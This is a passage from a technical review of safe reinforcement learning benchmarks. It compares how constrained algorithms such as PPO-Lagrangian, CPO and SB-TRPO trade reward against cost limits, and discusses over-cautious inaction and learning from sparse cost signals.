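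IP3O had fewer violations overall than eight other constrained algorithms on the speed-limit tasks and on Bullet-Safety-Gym, and came slightly behind the best algorithm on Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks. However, Hazra and colleagues used a different α for each group of tasks: 0.5 for speed limits, 0.1 for navigation and 1.0 for Bullet-Safety-Gym. On two of the speed-limit tasks, lowering α to 0.1 increased reward but led to frequent violations, while raising it above 0.5 made little further difference to safety. The method replaces the multiplier's learning rate with α and η, which also need tuning.

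### One limit for eight tasks

*CRAX* illustrates how much the effect of a limit depends on the task. It has eight tasks with three difficulty levels each, and it runs thousands of simulations in parallel on one graphics processor. Its designers could therefore repeat each main experiment ten times. They set the limit at 25 throughout, although some tasks use the graded costs described earlier and others use a fixed cost for each violation, such as touching a solid obstacle or leaving the permitted area. (The speed cost has both forms, and the fixed one is the default.)

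Episodes last from 200 to 2,000 steps. If the cost limit is 25 and each step in violation costs 1, a robot arm in the 200-step Reach task can touch a hazard for 12.5% of the episode, while a robot in the 2,000-step Velocity task can exceed the speed limit for only 1.25%. In Point Goal, the cost of a round hazard falls steadily from its full value at the centre to zero at the edge, so a straight path through the centre has an average cost of half the full value per step. If the full value is 1, the robot can take 50 steps on such paths before it reaches the limit, twice as many as with an indicator cost.

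Episode length also affects how quickly the penalty grows. The algorithms in *CRAX* divide the limit by the number of steps in the episode before updating the multiplier λ. An episode that exceeds the limit by 25 therefore changes λ ten times as much in Reach as in Velocity.

On the easiest versions of Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway, PPO, which ignores cost, had average costs of 20.2 and 15.0, already below the limit. These versions therefore test how well algorithms earn reward, but not how well they enforce a constraint.

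Grading algorithms as pass or fail at a cost of 25 can also make small differences look large. At the middle difficulty level, PPO-Lagrangian satisfied the limit on all eight tasks, while PPO with a PID multiplier satisfied it on only four. The four failures had costs of 25.2, 25.3, 26.1 and 26.5, so the worst was only 6% over the limit. An algorithm that tracks the limit closely will often end up slightly above it. PPO-Lagrangian passed partly by staying well below the limit. On Point Goal, its cost was 7.3 and its reward was 16.7, compared with a reward of 25.6 for the PID version.

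### Stricter and looser limits

*CRAX* also trained PPO-Lagrangian with cost limits of 15 and 35. The algorithm adapted to the new limits on every task. The reward fell much more when the limit was lowered by 10 than it rose when the limit was raised by 10.

This asymmetry follows from the definition of the problem. Suppose one policy is best for a limit of 15 and another is best for 35. An agent could toss a coin before each episode to decide which to follow. Its average cost would be at most 25, and its average reward would be halfway between theirs. The best policy for a limit of 25 must earn at least that much reward, so in theory the gain from raising the limit from 25 to 35 can't exceed the loss from lowering it to 15. In the earlier example with four hazards, each extra unit of the limit similarly allows a less valuable crossing than the one before.

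Poor tuning can easily make a cost limit appear to reduce reward more than it does, because reward also depends on training settings unrelated to safety. On the *CRAX* block-pushing task, changing one setting that restricts the size of policy updates raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward from 25 to 81, while its cost stayed at about 25.

Results at limits other than 25 are still rare. *SGPC* repeats its comparisons at 15 and 5, and Hazra and colleagues found that IP3O could satisfy a range of limits on two Goal tasks. Such tests are useful because an algorithm tuned to perform well at 25 may not perform well when a designer lowers the limit for safety.

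A limit of zero allows no cost at all, and some work, such as *SB-TRPO* (2025), pursues hard constraints of this kind. With a zero limit, the Lagrangian method can never lower λ, because the excess cost is never negative. Every accident during exploration permanently raises the penalty, and after enough of them the agent may ignore reward entirely.

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports that agents became overly cautious with a cost limit of zero on a robot-hand task and three walking or hopping tasks. The agents rarely failed, but they learned nothing about the task. The researchers raised the limit to 0.1 for all the algorithms they compared. If each failure has a cost of 1, this allows one failure in every ten episodes.

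## What agents trained on the default costs do

The agents in the benchmarks' own experiments fall into three groups. Some do the task and keep their average cost within the limit (useful avoidance). Others keep exceeding the limit even though training penalises them for it (continued violation). The third group is overcautious, meeting the limit but achieving almost nothing (near-inaction). Most papers report only return and cost. Readers can identify a violation from these two numbers, but they often can't tell whether a robot stayed still or drove around to no purpose.

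### Safety Gym

In 2019, Ray and colleagues trained agents with five algorithms on all 18 constrained environments, using three random seeds each. Two of the algorithms, PPO and TRPO, ignored cost. TRPO restricts how far each update can move the policy. The other three were CPO and the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO. The Point and Car robots trained for 10 million steps and the four-legged Doggo for 100 million.

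Each cell in the table gives an algorithm's final return as a percentage of PPO's, followed by its final excess cost (the part above the limit of 25) as a percentage of PPO's excess cost. For example, if PPO averaged a cost of 125 and another algorithm averaged 45, the second figure would be 20%.

| Environments | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 24% / 3% | 33% / 2% | 78% / 59% |
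| Level 1 | 35% / 3% | 51% / 2% | 95% / 76% |
| Level 2 | 13% / 2% | 15% / 1% | 62% / 43% |
| Point robot | 35% / 5% | 57% / 1% | 101% / 35% |
| Car robot | 37% / 0% | 37% / 2% | 79% / 36% |
| Doggo robot | 0% / 2% | 5% / 2% | 55% / 107% |

The Lagrangian methods roughly enforced the cost limit but lost most of the return. CPO kept most of the return but still exceeded the limit. In the more crowded level 2 scenes, the Lagrangian agents controlled cost as well as they did in level 1 but got less than half the return.

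The strongest evidence of useful avoidance is from TRPO-Lagrangian on the Point robot, which earned 57% of PPO's return with almost no excess cost. The comparison with PPO somewhat understates the effect of the constraint. TRPO without constraints earned 44% more than PPO on the same environments, so adding the constraint reduced TRPO's return by about 60%.

Results were worst on the Doggo robot. Agents trained on reward alone learned to walk to their goals, but the Lagrangian agents reached only 0% and 5% of PPO's return. CPO reached 55%, with more excess cost than PPO. Ray and colleagues conclude that these algorithms struggle to learn safe locomotion, although they can handle hazards on robots that are easier to move.

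Timing may be part of the reason. Doggo's design lets random actions carry it some distance, so it probably wanders into hazards long before it can steer. The penalty then rises while the robot has very little reward to lose, so it may learn to stay still. But the multiplier should fall again once the cost is under the limit, so timing can't be the whole explanation.

Ray and colleagues also rank every agent that meets the limit above every agent that doesn't. Under this rule, a Doggo that never moves ranks above one that reaches many goals with an average cost of 26. The rule makes sense if the limit marks a real boundary between safe and unsafe, but it counts an agent that barely acts as a success.

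### What a return near zero means

In the Goal tasks, a robot earns reward for getting closer to the goal and loses reward for moving away. A return of zero can therefore mean that the robot stayed parked or that it wandered and ended up as far from the goal as it started. A negative return means that it moved away from the goal.

The cost also helps show whether a robot is parked. A parked robot in a Goal task has a cost of zero, so a robot with a return near zero and a cost of 20 must be moving. A low return with almost no cost could mean that the robot is parked or that it is driving around an empty part of the floor.

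### Speed limits and buttons in Safety-Gymnasium

In a broader comparison published in 2023, Ji and colleagues trained eight constrained algorithms with a cost limit of 25 on six speed-limit tasks and 20 navigation tasks. The navigation tasks pair each of five robots with the first difficulty level of Circle, Goal, Push and Button. The table sorts all 208 combinations of algorithm and task by whether the agent met the limit and whether it earned more than 10% of PPO's return.

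| Tasks | Met the limit, return above 10% | Met the limit, return of 10% or less | Exceeded the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits | 44 | 0 | 4 |
| Push | 21 | 6 | 13 |
| Goal | 19 | 6 | 15 |
| Circle | 8 | 0 | 32 |
| Button | 0 | 13 | 27 |

Eleven of the 91 violations exceeded the limit by at most 10%, so some of those may be noise. The 10% cutoff is arbitrary, but raising it to 20% would reclassify only seven results.

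Speed limits produced by far the most useful avoidance. PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 98% lower than PPO's, and its reward was 45% lower. The lost reward probably reflects the speed limit rather than excessive caution, because even a perfect agent has to slow down. On HumanoidVelocity, all eight algorithms earned between 64% and 73% of PPO's return. Their results differ widely on other tasks, so such similar returns here strongly suggest that the speed limit caps what an agent can earn.

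Ji and colleagues also ran versions in which several agents each control part of one robot's body. A multi-agent form of PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the cost limit on all seven tasks they list and earned 28% to 60% of the unconstrained return. A multi-agent form of CPO exceeded the limit on four of the tasks.

Agents did much worse on the Button tasks. The highest return was 27% of PPO's, and the agent that earned it exceeded the limit. No agent that met the limit earned more than 10%. Even among the 31 Button results with a return of 10% or less, 18 were over the limit. With the Racecar robot, an algorithm called CUP earned nothing and still had an average cost of about 131.

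Some of the cost in Button tasks may come from moving gremlins hitting a parked robot. The rest must come from the robot driving through hazards or pressing wrong buttons. These agents had not learned to do the task or to avoid its dangers.

More recent studies report similar failures. Hazra and colleagues found in 2025 that two other constrained algorithms, PCPO and IPO, earned good returns on Goal and Button tasks but never learned a policy within the cost limit of 25. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), PPO-Lagrangian finished two million training steps with a return of 0.9 and an average cost of 43, under the same limit. Although the return was close to zero, the high cost shows that the agent was clearly not staying safe by standing still.

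An agent with a low cost isn't necessarily inactive, either. On AntPush1, seven of the eight algorithms in Ji and colleagues' comparison had an average cost that rounds to zero, yet they earned between 7% and 33% of PPO's return. On DoggoGoal1, three algorithms also had a cost of zero but earned 5% or less of PPO's return, so their agents are much more likely to have done almost nothing.

When PPO itself has learned badly, a high percentage of its return is a poor measure of how much reward an agent must give up for safety. On PointPush1, an algorithm called RCPO met the cost limit with 5.3 times PPO's return. A constraint can't raise the best achievable return, so PPO must have been far from the best policy.

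An agent's behavior also depends on the implementation of the algorithm that trains it. Ji and colleagues compared their library, SafePO, with OpenAI's older code for Safety Gym. On HumanoidVelocity, CPO's return was 71% of PPO's in SafePO and 5% in OpenAI's code, while PPO-Lagrangian's was 72% and 7%. All four agents were within the limit. The agents trained with OpenAI's code seem to have done almost nothing, although a humanoid that keeps falling over could also have a low return and a low cost. Either way, the speed limit can't be the cause, because the same algorithms did well under the same limit in SafePO.

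### Bullet-Safety-Gym

In 2022, Gronauer compared four constrained algorithms with TRPO, which ignored cost. He tried a grid of settings for each algorithm on each task, with four random seeds per setting, and reported the setting with the highest return among those that met the cost limit. If none met it, he reported the one with the smallest violation. The results therefore show each algorithm close to its best. The table gives the lowest and highest return among the four constrained algorithms, as a share of TRPO's return.

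| Robot | Circle | Run | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 72–96% | 9–25% | 11–55% |
| Car | 34–76% | 17–23% | 0–4% |
| Drone | 5–80% | 18–35% | 1–21% |
| Ant | 33–74% | 52–63% | 29–32% |

Circle is the clearest case of agents avoiding costs while still doing the task well. TRPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit with all four robots and kept 74% to 96% of the return. The robot can earn reward by moving quickly inside the safety zone, so it can stay safe and still make progress.

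The low returns in Run are harder to interpret because the task rewards running but limits speed. TRPO's cost was between 9 and 39 times the limit, so a Ball that earns 25% of TRPO's return may already be going about as fast as the rules permit. But some agents did fail, such as the PDO agents whose final costs were several times the limit.

On CarReach, every constrained algorithm earned at most 4% of TRPO's return. The cars were probably driving around without reaching their goals, rather than staying parked. Three of the algorithms had average costs between 7.8 and 8.8, just under the limit of 10, and PCPO exceeded it at 11.4. A parked car would be unlikely to touch obstacles for eight steps per episode unless they moved into it.

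The Ball robot kept up to 55% of its return on the same task. It can move in any direction, whereas the Car has to steer around obstacles, which may explain part of the gap.

In Safety Gym, CPO earned more reward than the Lagrangian methods and violated the limit more. Gronauer's results in Bullet-Safety-Gym also reverse this pattern. CPO met the limit on nine of the twelve Circle, Run and Reach tasks, but earned less than TRPO-Lagrangian on nine of the twelve. Gronauer gradually reduced the random noise in the agents' actions during training, and found this crucial for meeting the limit. He also chose the best setting for each task, which must have helped. An algorithm's apparent behaviour may thus depend a good deal on how it was tuned.

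### Systems that can't stand still

In most of these tasks, a robot can avoid nearly all cost by stopping. Doing nothing is much less attractive in safe-control-gym because its systems are unstable, so a pole falls if its cart is idle and a drone falls without thrust.

Yuan and colleagues compared controllers that use equations of motion with two reinforcement learning agents that don't, PPO and SAC. The controllers included LQR, a classical method based on a linear model of the system, and GP-MPC, which plans ahead with a learned model. All four could balance the pole and fly a drone around a circle with a radius of 1 metre, though the drone wobbled slowly around the path under PPO and SAC.

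PPO and SAC needed about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience to match the performance GP-MPC had before any training. GP-MPC then reached its best performance with at most a tenth of their data. Its starting model gave it a large advantage, even though the model overestimated the system's physical parameters by 150%.

The safety results on the cart-pole were closer. After training, GP-MPC and PPO with a safety layer violated the constraints for similar fractions of the time. So did a controller with a control barrier function, a filter that changes any command about to take the system out of a safe region. Ordinary PPO did worse than both GP-MPC and the filter.

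This is good evidence of useful avoidance, since the controllers had to keep the pole up to do well, but it is weak evidence about cost signals, because none of these methods had to learn where the danger was from a cost total. GP-MPC and the filter had the constraints as formulas, and ordinary PPO had no safety mechanism.

### Training for zero cost

A cost limit of 25 lets an agent drive through some hazards on the way to its goal. A limit of zero forbids this, but standard algorithms can still violate it. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested several of them with a zero limit on Safety Gym, and none reached zero violations even after training had converged.

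*SB-TRPO* (December 2025) gives a simple example of how CPO can get stuck under a zero limit. An agent can enter a second state, where the reward is, or stay out. Once inside, it can act safely or unsafely. The best policy is to enter and act safely. But an untrained agent sometimes acts unsafely inside, so entering has an expected cost, and CPO never makes entering more likely. The agent learns to stay out instead of learning to act safely inside. If it starts by entering 10% of the time, it can never earn more than 10% of the best possible return.

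The SB-TRPO algorithm tries to avoid this by never ignoring reward completely. Each update has three stages:

1. Find the step that would raise reward the most, and the step that would cut cost the most.
2. Work out the largest predicted cut in cost, and require a fraction β of it. The main experiments use β = 0.75.
3. Mix the two steps, with as much weight on reward as this requirement allows.

Suppose the cost step would cut the predicted cost by 2 and the reward step would raise it by 1. The mixture has to cut the cost by 1.5, so it weights the cost step by 5/6 and the reward step by 1/6. CPO would use only the cost step here.

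The paper compares SB-TRPO with ten earlier algorithms, all with a cost limit of zero, on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Each agent trained for 20 million steps, with five random seeds. Besides return and cost, the paper measures the safety probability, which is the share of episodes with no cost, and the safe reward, which is the average return when every unsafe episode counts as zero. The table gives some of the results for PointGoal2. C-TRPO is a variant of CPO.

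| Algorithm | Return | Average cost | Safety probability | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 15% | 0.95 |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% | 2.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% | 1.3 |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% | 1.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% | 0.09 |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% | −1.3 |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 88% | −2.2 |

CUP, FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian kept violating the constraint, while TRPO-Lagrangian, CPO and C-TRPO were safer but did nothing useful. A robot that never moved would almost certainly have a return of zero, a cost of zero and a safety probability of 100%, which would beat CPO and C-TRPO on every measure in the table. It would also beat six of the ten earlier algorithms on safe reward, because theirs was negative on this task.

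SB-TRPO is a better compromise than most of the others, but it is far from solving the task. About a third of its episodes still had a violation. Since its average cost across all episodes was 18, the unsafe ones must have averaged roughly 56. Its return of 2.4 is also low. Several of the agents that Tetteh and Fleming tested on PointGoal1, the easier version of the task, earned returns of about 25, though they exceeded a cost limit of 25.

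A cost limit of zero didn't always lead to inaction. On HopperVelocity, CPO and SB-TRPO both had a safety probability of 100%, with safe rewards of 880 and 860. C-TRPO also had a safety probability of 100% on this task, but its safe reward was only 4.2.

The paper also reran four of the earlier algorithms with a limit of 15. It argues that on the easier tasks the looser limit made agents much less safe without substantially improving their rewards. The SwimmerVelocity results fit this claim. Agents trained with the four algorithms were safe in 33% to 99% of episodes with the zero limit, but in fewer than 1% with the limit of 15. They had apparently learned to incur a small part of the allowed cost in almost every episode.

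The argument doesn't fit Car Circle, which the paper also lists among the easier tasks. With a small cost allowance instead of a zero limit, CPO's safe reward there rose from 0.96 to 8.3 and C-TRPO's from 0.54 to 11, even though unsafe episodes count as zero. Their safety probabilities fell from nearly 100% to 54% and 69%, respectively. On PointGoal2, C-TRPO's safe reward rose from −2.2 to 1.2 and its safety probability fell from 88% to 66%, close to SB-TRPO's results. The zero limit therefore seems to be largely why these two algorithms did so little.

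### Watching the agents

Watching the agents is the most direct way to tell inaction from other failures. *SB-TRPO* describes videos of trained agents on three of its tasks. In Car Circle, the CPO and C-TRPO agents moved back and forth near the centre of the circle, collecting some reward and rarely reaching the boundaries. In Car Goal, they stayed away from the area with the goals and hazards. In SwimmerVelocity, they sometimes swam backwards or stayed in place.

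The agent stands still only in the last of these behaviours. In the others, it keeps moving where there is little danger and little reward. This is consistent with the negative returns on the Goal tasks, which a stationary robot couldn't have.

The videos also show PPO-Lagrangian and CUP pursuing the goals in Car Goal but driving recklessly through hazards, while SB-TRPO steered slowly around them. TRPO-Lagrangian was unproductive and didn't avoid hazards reliably. These descriptions come from a paper proposing a competing algorithm and include no counts, so they show which behaviours occurred but not how often.

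*HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of camera-based tasks, maps where agents spend their time and notes that policies with quite different behaviour can have the same reward and cost. In the Precipice Plunge task, agents descend into a cave and can get hurt by falling. The maps show that PPO leaps straight down, while PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier follows a winding path that limits the damage, so it learned a safer way to do the task instead of giving up on it. In another task, Armament Burden, agents stay closer to the delivery zone as the difficulty increases.

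*Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) searches for the situations in which a trained network behaves unsafely. It found regions where the agent tended to collide and moved at almost zero speed. On an aquatic navigation task, PPO-Lagrangian and PPO with a fixed penalty had fewer collisions than ordinary PPO but reached the target less often.

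The researchers then used the regions they had found to build a layer that corrects unsafe commands. On these tasks, none of the agents collided when using this layer, and all of them reached the target more often than before.

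## Learning to avoid hazards when costs are rare

In *SB-TRPO*'s experiments, violations remained on the harder tasks even with algorithms that put safety first. The paper suggests this is partly due to factors that all the algorithms share, particularly sparse cost signals and the noise in updates computed from a limited number of episodes. The two are connected because an estimate based on a handful of costly steps is bound to be noisy.

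### Why rare costs are hard to learn from

Bullet-Safety-Gym's Gather task has the rarest costs in the benchmark. If each touch of a bomb adds a cost of 1, a Ball robot at Gronauer's cost limit of 0.2 per episode would touch a bomb about once every 1,250 steps. On the other 1,249 steps, the cost is zero whether the robot is far from every bomb or about to hit one.

The cost critic has somewhat more to learn from than these figures suggest. With γ = 0.99, touching a bomb adds at least 0.37 to the correct prediction for each of the 100 steps before it. Up to 8% of the Ball's steps would therefore have a sizeable future cost, although only 0.08% incur a cost themselves. But all those steps come from a few incidents, so the critic may learn the details of those incidents rather than what approaching a bomb generally looks like.

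Examples of bomb touches also become rarer as the agent improves. Gronauer's algorithms learn only from their latest batch of experience, which has 32,000 steps for the Ball and the Car. If each touch costs one unit, agents trained on reward alone would touch bombs about 63 times per batch with the Ball and 61 times with the Car. Agents that just meet the cost limit would do so about 26 and 13 times, so a Car agent that learns to meet the limit has almost four-fifths fewer examples to learn from.

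An agent may then forget what it has learned. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Lipton and colleagues, who found that agents tend to return periodically to dangerous states after forgetting them. A critic trained only on recent, mostly safe experience sees few examples that would keep its predictions for a bomb from drifting towards zero.

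Gao and colleagues also argue that critic errors tend to make an agent underestimate danger. Suppose two actions each have a true future cost of 1, and the critic's estimate for each is independently 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. If the agent picks the action with the lower estimate, that estimate will be 0.5 three times out of four and will average 0.75, even though the critic's estimates for each action average the true cost of 1.

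Critics trained with CPO or the PID Lagrangian method consistently predicted lower costs than the true costs averaged over 1,000 episodes. This bias can occur even when costs are common, but rare costs probably make it worse, because a critic with few examples makes larger errors.

Their remedy, MICE, stores unsafe states in a memory and adds an extra cost when the agent is in a similar state. Before normalisation, the extra cost is

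c_I = √(Σ K), with K = ξ / (distance² + ξ)

The sum is over the nearest stored states, ξ is 0.001, and the distance is between compressed versions of the states. With one stored state, the extra cost is 1 at that state and about 0.30 at a distance of 0.1. The critic learns from the environment's cost plus the weighted extra cost, and the weight changes to keep the critic from becoming too pessimistic.

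In experiments, MICE significantly reduced violations during training and kept reward comparable to that of other algorithms. Its memory holds unsafe states visited by the previous policy, which keeps it relevant to the current one. But if the previous policy was nearly safe, there may be little to store, so the method seems better suited to correcting the critic than to retaining what was learned much earlier in training.

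A model can still learn to predict costs after a long period without any. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) trained a model to predict the cost of each step while several agents jointly controlled a four-legged robot with a speed limit. The robot incurred no cost at first. In one version, costs appeared after about 400,000 interactions, and the model neither predicted false costs before then nor missed their start. But speeding is an easy case, because it produces plenty of examples. The paper didn't measure the model's accuracy on the rare, irreversible cost in its other test, the loss of units in a battle game.

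### How noisy is a measured cost of 0.2?

Both CPO and the Lagrangian method compare the limit with an average cost measured from a batch. The table estimates how reliable this average is for agents exactly at the limit in Gather. These estimates are calculated rather than measured experimentally, and they assume that each touch has a cost of 1, episodes run to full length and touches are independent. The random variation in a count of such events is about the square root of the average count, so the relative error is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of events.

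| Robot | Steps per batch | Episodes per batch | Expected touches | Random error in measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 32,000 | 128 | 26 | 20% |
| Car | 32,000 | 64 | 13 | 28% |
| Drone | 64,000 | 128 | 26 | 20% |
| Ant | 64,000 | 64 | 13 | 28% |

Even if the Car's policy stayed the same, about a third of batches would give an average cost below 0.14 or above 0.26. This noise would make the Lagrangian multiplier λ rise after some batches and fall after others. Cutting the error in the average cost to 10% would take about 100 touches, or 500 episodes, which is 125,000 steps for the Ball and 250,000 for the Car.

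Cost is much easier to measure at a limit of 25. Suppose each visit to a hazard lasts 20 steps and costs 20. A Ball agent at the limit would make 160 visits in 128 episodes, so the measured cost would have an error of about 8%. A Gather limit of 0.02 would make measurement harder, because the Car would average 1.3 touches per batch and more than a quarter of batches would have none. In those batches, the measured cost would be zero, and any pressure to avoid bombs would have to come from what the critic had learned from earlier batches.

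The policy update is even harder to estimate than the average cost. Gronauer's policy networks have two hidden layers of 64 units, which means more than 4,000 weights. The algorithm has to estimate which way to move all of them from the same 13 or 26 incidents.

### Why the Lagrangian method overshot in Gather

TRPO-Lagrangian was the strongest constrained algorithm in Gronauer's comparison, beating the other three on 10 of the 16 tasks, but it did worse in Gather. The table gives each algorithm's final cost as a multiple of the limit, followed by its return as a share of unconstrained TRPO's.

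| Robot | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | PDO | PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 1.09 / 75% | 0.82 / 71% | 0.91 / 75% | 0.98 / 85% |
| Car | 1.35 / 53% | 0.82 / 40% | 0.98 / 59% | 0.96 / 51% |
| Drone | 0.71 / 63% | 0.92 / 51% | 0.81 / 38% | 0.85 / 29% |
| Ant | 0.82 / 11% | 0.57 / 14% | 0.37 / 8% | 0.60 / 8% |

TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded the cost limit with the Ball and the Car, while CPO stayed 18% below it with both. CPO did so without the safety factor that Achiam and colleagues had added. Gronauer's selection rule implies that all nine settings he tried for TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit with these two robots.

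The Ball's overshoot may be noise. If its score came from one batch for each of the four random seeds, the calculation above gives an error of about 10%, slightly more than the 9% overshoot. For the Car, the error would be about 14%, so its 35% overshoot is less likely to be noise. Picking the smallest of nine violations would also tend to make the reported figure too low.

The rest of the table doesn't support the idea that rare costs defeat Lagrangian methods by making the measured cost too noisy. TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit with the Drone and the Ant, although they have as many expected touches per batch as the Ball and the Car, respectively. PDO, which also uses a running multiplier, met the limit with all four robots. Random errors should also largely cancel out over hundreds of updates, since the measured cost of a batch is about as likely to be too high as too low.

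A slow multiplier is at least as plausible an explanation. TRPO-Lagrangian updated its multiplier, λ, by plain gradient descent, so each change was proportional to the excess cost. A Car trained on reward alone exceeds the limit by about 0.76 in Gather and about 460 in Run, so with the same learning rate λ would rise about 600 times as fast in Run. The Car ended 0.07 over the limit in Gather, which adds only 0.007 to λ per update even at the highest learning rate Gronauer tried.

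PDO used Adam, which is much less affected by small costs. The Drone and the Ant also trained for 1,000 updates, compared with 500 for the Ball and the Car, which gave their multipliers more time to rise. Both facts fit the slow-multiplier explanation, although Gronauer didn't test it. An easy test would be to divide the excess by the limit before each update, or to try higher learning rates.

Rewards are sparse in Gather too, since the robot earns them only when it reaches an apple. With the Ant, all four constrained algorithms met the limit but earned at most 14% of TRPO's return, and the table can't show whether rare costs, rare rewards or the difficulty of walking held them back.

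### Sparse and dense costs in SafeCarRun

A better test would train the same algorithm on the same task with sparse and dense costs. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, from June 2026, appears to do this with SafeCarRun, a version of Bullet-Safety-Gym's Run task for the Car. The sparse cost is binary, and the dense cost adds information about the distance to the walls.

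The paper's algorithm, ITES, has a high-level policy that picks nearby subgoals and a low-level policy that moves the agent to them. A classifier, the cost model, predicts whether a state is safe, and a learned model of the environment is used to check the low-level policy's movements before the agent makes them. The comparison algorithm, SafeHIRO, also uses subgoals, but it needs a differentiable cost, whose slope indicates which way is safer. A binary cost has no useful slope, so SafeHIRO can't train on the sparse version.

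| Version | Algorithm | Reward | Cost measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | ITES | 750.1 | −228.7 |
| Sparse | SafeHIRO | could not train | could not train |
| Dense | ITES | 750.1 | −228.7 |
| Dense | SafeHIRO | 216 | −480 |

The cost measure can be negative because it depends on the car's speed and its distance from the walls. SafeHIRO was safer by this measure, but ITES earned about 3.5 times as much reward. According to the paper, ITES never entered the dangerous zone.

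ITES has identical figures in both versions. Two separate training runs would be unlikely to match to the last decimal place, and the paper notes that ITES doesn't use the distance information, so both rows probably come from one trained agent. If so, the table shows that ITES can work without a dense cost, but not whether a dense cost would have helped. The results also have no error bars, and the paper describes the task inconsistently, once as driving straight at the highest permitted speed and once as driving to a series of goals.

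The binary cost in SafeCarRun may not be rare. If each unsafe step costs 1, a Car trained on reward alone in Gronauer's version broke a limit on about 97% of steps, so it would have many examples of unsafe steps. SafeCarRun therefore tests binary costs more than rare ones.

ITES keeps old experience and trains its cost model on a balanced mix of safe and unsafe states, so the rare unsafe ones aren't lost among thousands of safe ones as the agent improves. In a maze task, the model recognised 20% to 30% of hazardous states after 30,000 random steps and needed about 500,000 steps to become reasonably accurate. Balancing makes danger look more common than it is, so the model's output should be more reliable for comparing two subgoals than for estimating an episode's cost to check against a limit.

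### Spreading one label over earlier steps

Another approach keeps the sparse label but works out which earlier steps led to it. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, do this for agents that learn only from recorded episodes. A monitor stops each recording at the first unsafe step and labels the episode 1. Episodes without a violation get 0. Their method, RCI, has three stages:

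1. Train a network to predict the episode's label from the part of the episode so far.
2. Set the cost of each step to the change in this prediction, and add a correction at the last step so that the costs sum to the true label.
3. Train a constrained agent on the recordings with these new costs.

Suppose a car ends up too close to another vehicle, and the network's predictions over four steps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The step costs are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, and a final correction of 0.1 brings the total to 1. The prediction rises most at the third step, perhaps when the car changed lanes. If the car had instead pulled back and finished safely with a final prediction of 0.2, the last step's cost, including the correction, would have been −0.6, and the total would have been 0. The risky lane change would still have had a cost when it happened, but the safe recovery would have cancelled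 it.

Gelo and colleagues prove that the new costs leave the constrained problem unchanged. Every episode keeps its original total cost, so every policy keeps its expected cost, and the same policies satisfy the limit. This holds even if the network predicts badly and puts costs on the wrong steps, because the correction restores the episode's total.

The proof uses undiscounted sums, although the paper defines its constraint with discounting. Under discounting, moving a cost earlier makes it count for more. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 at step 100 has a discounted value of 0.37. Moving half of it to step 50 raises the total to 0.49, about a third more. A discounted limit would therefore become stricter, by an amount that varies between episodes.

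The researchers tested RCI on a highway driving task and on a robot arm that has to reach a target without entering a spherical hazard. Each task had 5,000 recorded episodes from agents trained to ignore safety. For comparison, they trained the same kind of agent on the original sparse labels, on the output of a classifier that flagged unsafe steps, and on reward alone. They tried five cost limits, trained three policies for each setting, selected the policy with the fewest violations, and tested it over 1,000 new episodes.

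RCI had a lower violation rate than training on either the sparse labels or the classifier's output, and the paper reports an overall reduction of roughly fivefold. On the highway task, its return wasn't significantly different from that of the agent trained on reward alone (p = 0.35), but with only a handful of training runs, this test could easily miss a real loss of return.

Maps of the learned critics give the most direct evidence about sparse costs. The critic trained on the original labels predicted almost no cost except at the point of violation, even when the car was dangerously close to another vehicle. With RCI, the predicted cost rose gradually as the car approached traffic. Both critics learned from the same episodes, so the difference came from where the costs were placed. RCI was also less sensitive than the other methods to label errors, such as stop points shifted by up to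 15 steps or a fifth of the labels reversed.

These experiments cover only part of the problem of rare costs. Within an episode the signal is as sparse as possible, but the recordings come from reckless agents, so the dataset has plenty of violations. The dataset also doesn't change during training, so the agent can't run out of examples of violations by becoming safer. Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that the method also needs recordings with enough safe behaviour, handles only one binary constraint, and finds steps that tend to precede violations but may not cause them.

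*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) applies a similar idea to agents that keep collecting new experience, and it does use tasks from Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym. The agent never receives the cost or the limit, only labels for whether an episode, or the first part of one, was acceptable. A network gives each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the predicted probability that the episode is still acceptable. The learned cost of a step is the negative logarithm of its factor. For example, factors of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.5 give a probability of 0.49 and costs of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.69. Unlike RCI's costs, these can never be negative, so a later step can't cancel the cost of an earlier one.

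On the eight tasks in the main comparison, TraCeS had average costs of 11 to 24, all within the hidden limit of 25. PPO-Lagrangian, which received the true cost at every step, exceeded the limit on three. TraCeS earned 79% to 99% of PPO-Lagrangian's reward on seven tasks and more on the eighth. TraCeS needed about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled trajectories per task.

The result is impressive, but it doesn't show that sparse labels are better than full costs. The target for TraCeS is that at least 90% of episodes be acceptable, while PPO-Lagrangian only has to keep its average cost at 25, so the TraCeS target encourages staying further below the limit. The labels also came from the simulator, which rejected an episode once its total cost passed 25, so unsafe steps were common and only the feedback about them was sparse. In a small test with a human judge, TraCeS had fewer failures than two other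 methods after 100 labelled episodes per run, which suggests that the approach doesn't depend on perfect labels.

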